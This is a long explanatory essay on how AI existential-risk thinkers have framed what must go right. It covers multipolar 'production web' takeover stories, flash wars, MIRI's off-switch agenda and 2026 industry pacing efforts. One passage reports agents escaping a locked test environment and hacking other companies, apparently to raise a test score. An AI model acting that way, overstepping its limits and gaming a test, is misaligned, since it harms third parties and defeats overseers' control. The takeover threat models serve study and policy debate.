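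Dafoe thought that the superintelligence perspective identified a sufficient but not a necessary condition for existential risk from AI. A machine far more capable than everyone else would endanger humanity's future, but the danger could also arise without such a machine, for instance through the kind of great-power war or dictatorship he had described in 2018. Critics who find the superintelligence story far-fetched therefore haven't shown that AI is safe, and aligning the first superintelligence wouldn't prevent a disaster that happened before anyone built it.

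Some of Dafoe's examples threaten humanity only indirectly. If AI-driven propaganda made democracies worse at making sensible decisions, they would be less able to deal with the next danger, even if the bad decision-making didn't kill anyone by itself. Dafoe called these indirect threats risk factors and compared them to smoking, because a policy that reduces smoking can do more against cancer than better chemotherapy.

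Dafoe's most general example is *value erosion*, which he had already raised in his 2018 agenda. A race can make developers neglect safety, and Dafoe observed that it can also make people sacrifice anything else they value that makes them less competitive.

Suppose two companies use AI to run their operations, and one requires a person to approve every major decision. That company takes a day to answer customers, while its competitor takes a minute. Customers and investors start to leave, so the careful company has to drop the rule or shrink, even if nobody involved dislikes human judgement. Dafoe suggested that global competition might already be eroding privacy, relative equality and markets free of monopolies. In the long run, the countries, companies or AI systems that remain could be the ones that gave up the most of what people value, and they might make the loss permanent.

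Competition doesn't always have this effect. Rich countries have kept paid holidays and bans on child labour for generations without being poorer than countries that lack them. A value is in danger only if keeping it puts competitors at a large disadvantage and nobody can enforce a rule that protects it. Companies and governments currently need people as workers, customers and soldiers, which gives people some bargaining power. One reason to expect AI to make things worse is that people might lose much of that power if machines could fill all those roles.

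### A list of everything to avoid

In *The Main Sources of AI Risk?* (2019), Wei Dai tried to list everything people would have to avoid to eliminate most of the existential risk from AI. The list grew from 26 items to 35 by August 2021, after the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo offered to maintain it. Many are alignment failures, such as a system that learns the wrong goals. Others could happen even with AI that people control. The AI's owners might cause a moral disaster before they were wise enough to recognise it, or somebody might deliberately corrupt other people's values. People might also slowly lose influence because they, and the AIs that served them, couldn't compete.

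The list is an early version of the multi-condition view, because each problem on it implies something that has to go right. Dai wanted to stress that AI risk is disjunctive, meaning that any one of several things could cause a disaster. A related post, *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, responds to a critic who thought that a local intelligence explosion was still the main reason for concern. One of its reasons is that people's property rights probably wouldn't survive once AIs were far more capable than people, even if no single AI had pulled ahead of the others.

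Long lists can make a risk look bigger than it is. Suppose 35 dangers each had a 2% chance of happening, an invented figure. The chance of at least one would be about 51% if they were independent, but only 2% if they all had the same underlying cause and always happened together. Dai warned that some items were causes or special cases of others. One commenter hoped that simple solutions would deal with several items at once, and compared a separate fix for each to a statistical model that fits its data too closely. Kokotajlo later suggested replacing the list with a gigantic Venn diagram.

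In June 2019, Dai added the possibility that people solve alignment for one person and one AI but fail to learn how to handle alignment when there are many people and many AIs. William Saunders, who proposed the item, thought Andrew Critch had already talked about it.

### Many people and many systems

Critch, a former research fellow at MIRI, was at the University of California, Berkeley, by 2020. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) described the relationship between people and AI as delegation, and classified it by the number of people and the number of AI systems involved.

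| | One AI system | Many AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| **One person or organisation** | An assistant books its user's holiday | A company runs hundreds of AI agents |
| **Many people or organisations** | Several ministries share one planning system | Rival investors' programs trade in the same market |

The examples in the table are only illustrations. Most research on catastrophic risk had concentrated on the top left cell, where a single human stakeholder delegates to a single AI system. Critch and Krueger argued that this situation wouldn't last long after someone learned to delegate effectively to a powerful system. Outsiders would demand a share of control, and the makers might disagree about how to use the system. The makers would also have a reason to sell copies, and other laboratories would have a reason to build their own systems.

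Critch and Krueger gave evidence both that people would cope and that they would not. In 1987, countries agreed to restrict the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only 14 years after scientists discovered the problem. But in May 2010, competing investors' trading programs helped cause a "flash crash" on the stock market. They declined to predict which example AI would resemble, and concluded only that it would be wise to prepare. This conclusion is modest, because it implies that aligning one system with one user doesn't guarantee that people would cope, but not that they would fail.

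Their argument also didn't depend on superintelligence. A virus can kill a much cleverer animal just by copying itself faster than the animal's immune system can respond, and they thought AI might become unstoppable through some similarly narrow ability. However, they used "misaligned" in an unusual sense, applying it to any unstoppable AI technology that humanity couldn't survive, including a whole economy of machines. By that definition, a collection of systems can be misaligned even if each serves its owner faithfully.

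In a post that November, Critch argued that people worried about existential risk were concentrating too much on alignment. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, agreed that aligning one system with its user and aligning all systems with society were separate problems, but was less sure that the second should be the main focus. Christiano asked why companies and governments couldn't simply use their aligned AI to represent their shareholders and citizens. Critch answered with stories about the kind of failure that he thought accounted for most of the chance that AI would cause human extinction.

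### An economy that stops needing people

The main story, in Critch (2021), *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, is about a "production web" of automated companies. It goes roughly like this:

1. Researchers publish a new method for combining language skills with planning, and competing companies use it to make software that advises managers.
2. The software becomes good enough to manage staff directly. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry.
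3. The most automated companies, in fields such as materials, construction and manufacturing, trade more and more with one another. Eventually they can keep going without supplies from anyone else. Software and robots replace their last workers, who receive generous payments.
4. Goods become extremely cheap. The companies make deals too quickly for ordinary banks, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose track of what they are doing.
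5. Even the companies' own boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only appeasing them. Low prices make it almost impossible to prove harm in court.
6. People finally realise that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival. By then they depend on the companies, whose facilities are also too well defended to shut down.
7. The companies no longer need to appease anyone. They gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until humans can't survive.

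The last step depends on what Critch and Krueger called human fragility. People need air, water, food and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines can work under the sea or on Mars. A machine economy could therefore kill people as a side effect of expanding, just as human industry has destroyed the habitats of other animals.

Critch then changed the details of the story but kept the ending. In one version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate themselves and governments demand better reports, but countries with looser rules boom and stricter ones relax theirs to keep up. Critch called this a *robust agent-agnostic process* and compared it to friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. In the story, competition keeps everyone moving in the same direction,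 so realigning or closing one company might not change much. Other researchers later developed a similar worry under the name gradual disempowerment.

One admirer of the post still found its economics unconvincing. The stories depend on a large part of the economy always adopting whatever is most efficient, but big organisations can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may object to being served by machines.

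### Christiano's reply

Christiano had told a similar story in 2019, about institutions that pursue what they can measure, but he thought both his story and Critch's described failures of alignment. He argued that a company whose AI really served its shareholders would also automate, compete and produce as much as possible. It would then pass the proceeds on to them, and they could spend the money on food and clean air. If oxygen ran short, he thought, aligned machines would work as hard to secure it as other machines worked to build factories.

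Christiano also argued that aligned AI would warn people. An AI chief executive that saw where things were going would explain the situation to the board and ask for its help in avoiding an outcome that was terrible for every company's owners. He asked at what point in the story this would fail.

Critch answered that a company's board might not listen to its AI. In his scenario, the AI at first meets the board regularly and adjusts to its feedback. But these meetings slow the company down and rival boards are dropping theirs, so the board tells the AI to act with fewer checks. The AI might warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board would like the others to stop cutting checks, but they never reach an agreement, and competition law might even hinder one.

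Part of the disagreement was about what "aligned" means. To Christiano, an AI that keeps its owner happy day to day while drifting away from what the owner really wants is clearly misaligned. Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree, and warned against calling a system "aligned" when it is only very nearly aligned. A system that gets each decision right with probability 0.9999 has practically no chance of getting a million in a row right. This matters only if a single mistake is fatal or nobody corrects mistakes along the way.

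Their real disagreement was over how much of a competitive advantage companies or countries gain by ignoring human values. Christiano thought it was tiny, unless alignment turned out to be hard. He estimated that if most investors save 99% of their income, and one saves 95% and spends the rest on living well, that investor's share of the world would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. A simple calculation shows how much the outcome depends on the size of the disadvantage. Two groups start out equal, and the group that ignores human values grows 10,000-fold. The other group's growth rate is lower by the percentage in the left-hand column, so "10%" could mean growing at 9% a year instead of 10%.

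| Reduction in growth rate | Final size compared with the faster group |
|---|---|
| 1% | 91% |
| 4% | 69% |
| 10% | 40% |
| 50% | 1% |

Christiano's investor belongs in the 4% row if growth is proportional to saving, so his estimate of the loss was, if anything, a little high. A very rich economy could keep everyone alive and comfortable for much less than 4% of its output. Critch agreed that the cost would be tiny in the long run, but he worried about the early years, when waiting for human approval might make a company far slower than its rivals. If the disadvantage in those years is closer to 50%, the careful companies could almost disappear before it shrinks. Neither had data on how large the early disadvantage would be.

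Critch also thought that the parts of each society devoted to production might cooperate with one another more easily than whole societies could, because "produce more" is a simpler goal than everything else people want. Christiano didn't see why they would. He argued that an American manufacturer that gave its methods away to Chinese rivals would do worse than one that sold them, so competition should eliminate that kind of cooperation.

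Carl Shulman, who sided with Christiano, noted that the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion a year and China more than $14 trillion, out of a world total of about $130 trillion. He argued that a handful of governments could therefore force companies to slow down, and that truthful AI advisers would warn those governments' leaders that everyone, including them, would die otherwise. Shulman thought most of the risk would disappear if AI tried to help its users and didn't lie to them or murder them. Critch still saw at least a 10% chance that competing cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out this century. He put the chance of a takeover by a single power at about 3% at most.

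Shah thought that Critch's economic story depended on failures of both alignment and coordination, and that it wouldn't be very plausible if people fixed either one. Critch agreed. This weakens the story as an argument that alignment isn't enough, because very good alignment might have prevented the disaster by itself. Good coordination might also make up for mediocre alignment. Shah guessed that an extra technical researcher would usually do more good by working on alignment. Critch wanted more newcomers to work on cooperation, since trillion-dollar companies already had a commercial reason to make their systems do what the companies wanted.

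Critch also described a "flash war", which is a harder case for Christiano's side. Two countries use AI to monitor each other's arsenals, and each promises to retaliate with all its weapons if attacked. One system malfunctions and falsely reports an attack, and the war that follows kills everyone. More reliable systems would help, but so would reducing the distrust that led both countries to make such a threat.

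Another commenter suggested a version in which the AIs are loyal but bad at bargaining. They advise their leaders to threaten automatic retaliation, and the leaders trust them because they have been right about so much else. Shulman doubted that any government would give such complete control of its nuclear weapons to systems that were so bad at predicting the result. The commenter was less sure of this, because leaders had trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before.

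## Two opposite reasons for turning to policy, 2022–2026

Critch wanted more people to work on cooperation because he thought competition could kill everyone even if AI systems were well aligned. After 2022, many people in the field turned to policy, but some of the best known did so because they had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time. They wanted governments to stop companies from building superintelligence.

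Others turned to policy because they were more hopeful. They thought fairly ordinary measures, such as safety standards or a slower pace, could make a real difference, or that misuse and dictatorship were dangers in their own right. Both groups could support the same law, so they are easier to tell apart by which of the three earlier claims each relied on: (a) that politics decides whether alignment gets done, (b) that a good outcome needs more than alignment, or (c) that catastrophe can come without misalignment.

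### Despair about alignment

Yudkowsky had long hoped that somebody would build a friendly superintelligence before anyone built an unfriendly one. In April 2022, he announced a "Death With Dignity" strategy, writing that humanity probably wouldn't survive but that people should try to improve its odds anyway. In June, he published *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect human extinction.

Passages quoted in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) show that at that point he didn't think politics offered a way out either. He thought that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's researchers would destroy the world perhaps a year later. He also expected that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. Restraint by the most powerful developers would therefore only postpone the deadline. The one exception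 he allowed was a complete worldwide halt to progress in both computer hardware and software.

Within a year Yudkowsky was calling for something close to that exception. In March 2023, an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. He answered in *Time* magazine that this was far too little. He wanted an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies, and said that countries should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules. His view of the technical problem hadn't changed. If many developers will soon be able to build such powerful systems, a slowdown is nearly useless unless it covers all of them.

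MIRI changed direction at about the same time. It began to move its focus from technical research to policy and communications in mid-2023 and announced this in early 2024, according to Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the institute's technical governance team. The agenda lists about 400 research questions and compares four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. The team's favourite is an "off switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions needed to stop dangerous AI development on demand, followed at some point by a global halt. The team rated how much of each main risk would remain:

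| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and global halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US government project to get there first | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, much as in 2025 | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

"Lock-in" here means that harmful values or conditions become permanent, for example under a stable worldwide dictatorship. Misuse, war and lock-in could all happen with AI that does what its users want, so Barnett and Scher accept claim (c). They even list as a drawback that a halt isn't a complete strategy. But they call loss of control the default result of building superintelligence soon, and they chose the off switch mainly because of that risk. The halt would last until researchers had good reason to think they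 could resume without a catastrophe, possibly after decades of work. For them, policy mostly buys time to work on one unsolved problem, which is claim (a).

Yudkowsky and Soares stated the view most bluntly in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead*, part of the book's online supplement, responds to the idea that the good guys should make sure they have the lead. It argues that AI engineers are worse placed than the operators at Chernobyl, who had a reactor that scientists understood well in theory and careful safety manuals, which they neglected. AI engineers have no such theory or manuals, and they can't make a system do what they intend. It concludes that everyone dies if superintelligence is built, whether good or bad people build it and whoever wins the race.

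Like Scott Alexander's remark about Dr Evil, this argument holds only *as long as nobody can align the machine*. It supports the claim that alignment is necessary but leaves open whether it would be sufficient. Someone this pessimistic can ignore the second question in practice, because if the chance of solving alignment in time is 1%, the chance of a good outcome with superintelligence can't be above 1%, however well everything else goes.

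How drastic the policy has to be depends on how much time alignment needs. In a 2025 online discussion of MIRI's case, one defender compared AI to a dragon growing up in a city. Its keepers can learn a lot while it is small, but whether it matures in a day or a decade, what they learn has to work the first time on a dragon that could burn the city down. If two dozen things change as it grows, and the keepers see early signs of twelve and foresee six of the others, the remaining six will still surprise them.

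A critic agreed that there would be a first critical try but saw no reason to assume it would fail. The critic argued that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so a pessimist has to say which differences would make the safety methods fail. The critic also thought three years with AI at roughly the human level would make a takeover about a third as likely. The defender expected even the best ideas from those years to fail at the critical moment, but allowed that if a couple of extra years were enough, the world might be able to get them through something less drastic than a worldwide shutdown. Both were arguing within claim (a), since they disagreed about how hard alignment is and how long a delay it requires.

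### A case for delay without despair

Grace was much less pessimistic than Yudkowsky. In a survey of AI researchers that she helped run, the median estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity was 5–10%, and she wrote that about half of the respondents were more worried than she was. She still thought that slowing AI down deserved far more attention. She argued that people in her circle had spent fifteen years trying to design a godlike, perfectly good machine, yet dismissed a slowdown because it would require coordinating many people.

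She pointed out that societies often hold back valuable technologies. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. Most countries have barely tried to modify human genes, even though they never explicitly agreed not to. These examples show that restraint is possible, but the incentives to build AI may be stronger, since no government expected human gene editing to win a war or double the size of its economy.

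Grace also questioned whether developers are in an arms race at all. In one of her games, two players each have 10 units of wealth, and building AI costs 1 unit. A player who builds alone takes everything the other has. If both build, neither takes anything. But if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both players lose their 10 units to a catastrophe. On average, a player gains or loses the following:

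| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Player holds back** | 0 | −10 |
| **Player builds** | −1 | −6 |

Each player does best by copying the other, so both will hold back if each trusts the other to do so. With the same stakes, building is better whatever the rival does if the chance of catastrophe is below 45%, and holding back is always better if it is above 90%. Counting extinction as a loss of much more than 10 units would lower the 45% figure. It wouldn't affect the 90% figure, because once the rival builds, the player faces the same danger whether or not it builds too.

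The game helps explain why the two groups want different things from governments. Someone as sure of disaster as Yudkowsky thinks nobody gains by racing, so they see the main task as convincing leaders of the danger. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 10% thinks rivals have a real incentive to build, and will want inspections and penalties to restrain them.

Even then, racing isn't always the best response to a rival who races. In a more detailed model, Grace assumed that unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, that the rival puts all its effort into speed, and that half of the player's safety work also makes the rival's system safer. Under these assumptions, the player should still put all its effort into safety, even though it will certainly lose the race, because making the rival's system safer is worth more than a chance of winning with an unsafe one.

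Most of the essay is about misaligned AI and rests on claim (a). Grace thought even a year or two of delay would be worthwhile, because research would continue and public opinion or relations between countries might improve. Her models include a small chance that somebody solves alignment and then makes badly chosen values permanent, which is claim (b), but her case for slowing down doesn't depend on it.

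In 2023, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, replied to Yudkowsky's talk of dying with dignity. He gave humanity a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even in an undignified future, in which the field working on the problem hardly grew and made no surprising discoveries. He thought roughly human-level AI might be easy to align. Companies might try to provoke their own models into misbehaving and train some systems to report on others, partly to avoid lawsuits. The world would then have many fairly trustworthy AIs, which could search for an alignment method that works on stronger systems, help prove the danger to governments, or find and fix so many security holes that a hostile AI would have trouble escaping.

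Karnofsky himself said that every step could fail. He also expected training to become more dangerous as developers began to reward AI systems for the results of long tasks instead of checking each step, and developers have since moved a long way in that direction. But he thought most successful human projects look like a mess up close, and that a person who sleeps under a bed net with large holes may still avoid malaria. On this view, standards, monitoring and good relations with regulators each improve the odds a little. People who think only a miracle can save humanity see less value in such measures, except as a way to gain time for one to happen.

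Karnofsky was writing only about takeover, though he mentioned that AI brings other risks. His moderate programme and Yudkowsky's proposed shutdown therefore both rest mainly on claim (a).

### The public statements of 2023 and 2025

Public statements about AI risk needed wording that people with different fears could accept. The pause letter of March 2023, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, mentioned propaganda and the automation of jobs as well as loss of control. In May, hundreds of experts signed a single sentence that gave the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) quotes the sentence in full. It gives no details of how the extinction would happen, so a person could sign because of misaligned machines, engineered viruses or both.

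The British government was more specific when it planned that November's Bletchley summit. It chose to focus on misuse, such as using AI to plan a biological attack, and on loss of control over advanced systems that people would want to align with their values and intentions. Misuse belongs under claim (c) if the attack is bad enough, and loss of control under (a). Hadshar notes that some scholars, including Critch and Krueger, had described a third path, in which catastrophe results from interactions among many systems, but the summit did not prioritize it. The government had now accepted that obedient AI could be very dangerous, but mainly when used by someone malicious.

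In 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that the work would be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. MIRI wanted development to stop until somebody solved the alignment problem. The institute's requirement of public support could keep its ban in place even after that, if people didn't want even a safe superintelligence. This fits claim (b) and shows that similar bans can rest on different ideas of when they should end.

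### "Pacing the Frontier"

By 2026, AI companies were talking about slowing down. In June, Anthropic suggested a globally coordinated slowdown or temporary pause because AI might soon be able to improve itself without human oversight, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its own agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies, apparently to get a better score on a cybersecurity test.

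After the incident, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that developers might have to control the pace of AI so that society had time to "harden" against its new abilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The incident was a failure of alignment, since nobody had told the agents to attack anyone. But better defences would also help protect society from criminals with obedient AI, so Altman's reason for slowing down applies to (c) as well as (a).

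A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reports 1,224 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed the letter. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

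The danger they described most clearly was that AI might start to do AI research, and then improve faster than people could understand or control it. That is a reason of type (a), but they also wanted time to "address emerging risks", which could mean almost anything. The signatories' own explanations varied a great deal:

- A safety researcher at Google DeepMind wrote that people can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will *keep* behaving well when it matters.
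- Micah Carroll of OpenAI was worried about misuse as well as misalignment, and feared a race between countries that nobody would win.
- Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it would be negligent to have no plan for one.
- Another OpenAI employee opposed stopping, doubted that alignment is something people solve once, and looked forward to living alongside many superintelligences.

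Nate Soares complained that the letter's phrase "emerging risks" had two meanings. He suspected ordinary readers would think of models breaking out of their enclosures, while signatories would mean machines that replace humanity. He also thought human security measures would be useless against a self-improving superintelligence. Mowshowitz answered that the ambiguity was deliberate and correct, since a more explicit letter would have attracted fewer people.

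That was probably good politics, but it makes the letter poor evidence of what the signatories think has to go right. Any of the six hundred could have signed because they expect alignment to fail or because they mainly fear terrorists. Growth in policy work is poor evidence for the same reason. When MIRI changed direction, it added to the number of organisations working on AI policy, but it still regarded misalignment as the main danger. It would be more informative to ask people what they would still worry about if alignment were solved. Those who answered "very little" would hold the alignment-first view, even if they worked full-time on treaties.

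Some politicians also give reasons that fit that view. In September 2026, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws asked the companies to agree on a common framework for pacing (New York State Assembly, 2026). They wanted the companies to cooperate until progress on alignment and safety had clearly overtaken progress in capabilities.

### Amodei's speed limit and the White House accord

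In an essay that September, Amodei called for a slowdown. He wanted companies to give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, and democratic governments to manage the pace of AI together with the industry. He also wanted the United States to work with China on safety while keeping its export controls. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole.

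The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that Anthropic had adopted a voluntary 14-day wait and postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The 14-day wait is less than a quarter as long as the one Amodei wants the law to require. The race models would predict this difference, since a law also slows a company's rivals.

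Amodei names three dangers: misuse, loss of control, and authoritarian states building powerful AI before democracies do. The first and third don't require misalignment, so his proposals rest on (c) as well as (a). He cares a great deal about who builds powerful AI first, and this is one of his reasons for rejecting a pause, while Yudkowsky and Soares think it makes no difference. But he also believes people can build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares about politics therefore comes largely from a disagreement about how hard alignment is.

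Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticises that belief more than any other part of the essay. Amodei says that the right choices can make the risks very small, and Mowshowitz objects that Amodei gives no argument for this. If careful work isn't enough to control a superintelligence, a delay of 90 days won't help much.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already criticised the September essay for a different reason. Karpf agreed that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but doubted that the industry should regulate itself, and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race. This objection belongs with (b), because the question of who sets the pace, and for whose benefit, would remain even if every model were perfectly aligned.

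The official response so far has been milder. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" in the accord's title is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

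In December, the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Good internal controls might catch a misaligned model, a customer designing a weapon or an employee stealing the software, so people can support the accord on the basis of (a) or (c). How much it achieves will depend on what the auditors can examine and whether the companies act on the findings, since a company that ignored its auditors would be breaking only a voluntary promise.

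## Lists of what a good outcome requires, 2023–2026

The one-sentence statement of May 2023 left out how AI might cause extinction. Two surveys that appeared soon afterwards tried to fill the gap. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, sorted the dangers into four categories by cause:

- **Malicious use:** somebody deliberately uses AI to do harm, for example to design a deadlier virus.
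- **AI race:** competition leads companies or armies to deploy unsafe systems, or to hand over too many decisions to them.
- **Organisational risks:** a developer has an accident or lets someone steal its system, perhaps because managers ignored warnings.
- **Rogue AIs:** people lose control of systems that pursue goals of their own.

Alignment research deals mainly with rogue AIs. The other dangers can worsen that risk and one another. In one example from the survey, a race leads a company to spend less on security, its system leaks, and somebody uses it in an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues thought work on existential risk had concentrated on targeted measures, such as technical research on control. They also wanted broader measures, including legal liability, audits and international coordination.

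Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, classified dangers by who is responsible for them. They asked a series of yes-or-no questions:

1. Is one group mainly accountable for creating the technology? If not, the harm comes from *diffusion of responsibility*.
2. Did the creators expect it to have a major impact? If not, it was *bigger than expected*, like a research prototype that escapes from a laboratory.
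3. Did they expect a substantial risk? If not, it was *worse than expected*.
4. Did they intend any harm? If not, they showed *wilful indifference*, as a company does when it accepts pollution for the sake of profit.
5. Were they acting for a government? If not, this is *criminal weaponisation*, and if so, it is *state weaponisation*.

Every case fits one of the six types, though Critch and Russell admitted that completeness alone is worth little. Disasters could also be sorted completely by an irrelevant feature, such as the date. Their questions are useful because they draw attention to harms with no obvious culprit. In one of their stories, employers use an algorithm to screen out applicants who are likely to be arrested. Some of the rejected applicants steal to meet basic needs, police use the same algorithm to decide whom to investigate, and the arrests confirm its predictions. Nobody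 planned this, and the algorithm's predictions may have been accurate for each user.

Stuart Russell, an AI researcher, had earlier modelled humanity and its machines as one person with one machine, the simple case that Critch and Krueger thought wouldn't last. In the survey, he agreed that this model was not enough.

### From dangers to conditions

A list of conditions for a good outcome is a stronger claim than a list of dangers, even if each condition is only a danger reworded, as when "an engineered plague might kill everyone" becomes "nobody releases an engineered plague". A survey of dangers can be useful even if it leaves something out, but a list of conditions suggests that things will go well once every item is in place. Anyone writing such a list also has to decide what "well" means, since a world that avoids every disaster could still be a poor one.

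Hendrycks and colleagues gave a partial list of what a good outcome requires by ending their discussion of each category of risk with a "positive vision". For rogue AIs, they imagined that people would understand their systems well enough to know that none was deceiving them. Beyond preventing a rebellion, they also wanted AI to promote a diverse set of values and to leave room for correction as human values change.

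In a simple model from around the same time, loosely inspired by a conversation with Nate Soares of MIRI, a good outcome requires alignment research, cautious deployment and coordination. Cautious deployment means that whoever could switch on a dangerous system recognises the danger and holds back. Coordination is meant to keep developers from feeling pressure to deploy before they are ready.

Humanity needs a total of 100 points from the three pillars to survive, which could be split 33, 33 and 34, or 90, 5 and 5. Success on one pillar can also make another easier. If researchers learned to tell what an AI was thinking, they might earn 60 points for alignment and then easily earn another 60 for deployment, because everyone could see which systems were safe.

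Adding points lets a great success on one condition make up for a very low score on another, which isn't possible when chances are multiplied. The model still requires at least a little success on every condition, because even a cheap and reliable alignment method is useless if the leading developers don't adopt it.

In one scenario, Google DeepMind has a large, well-run alignment team and is almost ready to deploy a safe system. It then receives a false report that Microsoft is about to deploy its own system, so it hurries and everybody dies. In another, the United States and China fail to reach any agreement and hardly anyone works on the right technical problem, but both governments understand the danger so well that neither deploys anything for 50 years. By then, human minds running on computers have solved alignment.

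All three pillars reflect claim (a), that politics matters because it decides whether alignment gets done. The model assumes that deploying an unaligned system means doom and deploying an aligned one means success, although it lists the second assumption as something to clarify. So a list of several conditions can still express the alignment-first view. One reader suggested adding another condition, that people *use* an aligned system well.

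The April 2023 conference paper that separated task preferences from human and idealised values is about that further condition. It covers the problems that would remain if AI did its tasks helpfully and had no wish to cause a catastrophe. Some are familiar dangers. For example, a criminal could strip the safeguards from a freely available model or trick a well-protected one. Others concern how good the future is. Settlers might spread wild animals to other planets, along with the hunger and disease that many of them suffer on Earth. People might also create vast numbers of digital minds without knowing how to tell whether those minds were in pain.

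For each problem, the paper examines whether AI would help solve it faster than AI would worsen it, and whether the people using AI would want to solve it. The two can differ. An advanced AI could perhaps design gentler ecosystems, but most people would rather preserve nature as it is. The same difficulty applies to moral progress. Someone in medieval Europe would have rejected views about homosexuality that they might have accepted after long reflection, and an AI that gave them what they asked for wouldn't have changed their mind.

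A 2025 essay has a shorter list and a lower standard of success. It goes through three problems in order, each of which could remain after people had solved the previous ones:

- **Coordination.** Developers know how to align AI but skip some of the work because they are afraid of falling behind.
- **Power.** Everyone deploys aligned systems, but whoever gets there first gains lasting military, economic or political dominance.
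- **The economy.** The leader chooses not to dominate anyone, but AI does all the work and people have no bargaining power left.

The usual answer to the last problem is a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. The essay compares an automated country to one that lives off its oil. Such countries often have poor institutions because the government doesn't depend on its citizens' work. A government that doesn't need its citizens might stop paying them. It is also hard to imagine the United States sending large payments to people in Russia and China.

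One reader of the essay objected that a company with a working alignment method would have every reason to use it, since otherwise everyone would die, including its own staff. The reader also saw no need for people to keep economic power, because an aligned AI would use the world's resources for their benefit. The author replied that an AI could serve its creators well and still be bad for everyone else. The reader then admitted to having used "alignment" to mean obedience to the AI's makers in one objection and devotion to humanity in the other.

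### Ten grand challenges

The longest of these lists appeared in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025). The paper argued against the alignment-first view, rejecting the "all or nothing" idea that humanity either fails at alignment and loses everything, or succeeds and then uses AI to solve its other problems.

In "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expected AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. To show what that would be like, they imagined the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The first atomic bomb would fall on Hiroshima three months after the start of the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. People would still think at their normal speed, so it would be as if everyone in the real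 century had been awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

The most important decisions in such a period concern what they call grand challenges. These are developments where decisions change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%, on a scale from immediate painless extinction to the best civilisation possible. This is a much lower bar than an existential catastrophe. If a dictatorship might permanently seize 1% of all resources, reducing the future's value by 1%, a decision that changed the chance of this by ten percentage points would just qualify, since it would change expected value by 0.1%. For extinction, a change of 0.1 percentage points would be enough.

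"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" lists ten challenges, which are AI takeover, highly destructive technologies, concentration of power, value lock-in, AI agents and digital minds, space governance, new competitive pressures, disruption of people's ability to reason, abundance, and unknown unknowns. It discusses takeover only briefly because others had already covered it. Many of the remaining challenges are old concerns that rapid technological change would make urgent. For instance, if industry grew a thousandfold, the number of nuclear warheads could too.

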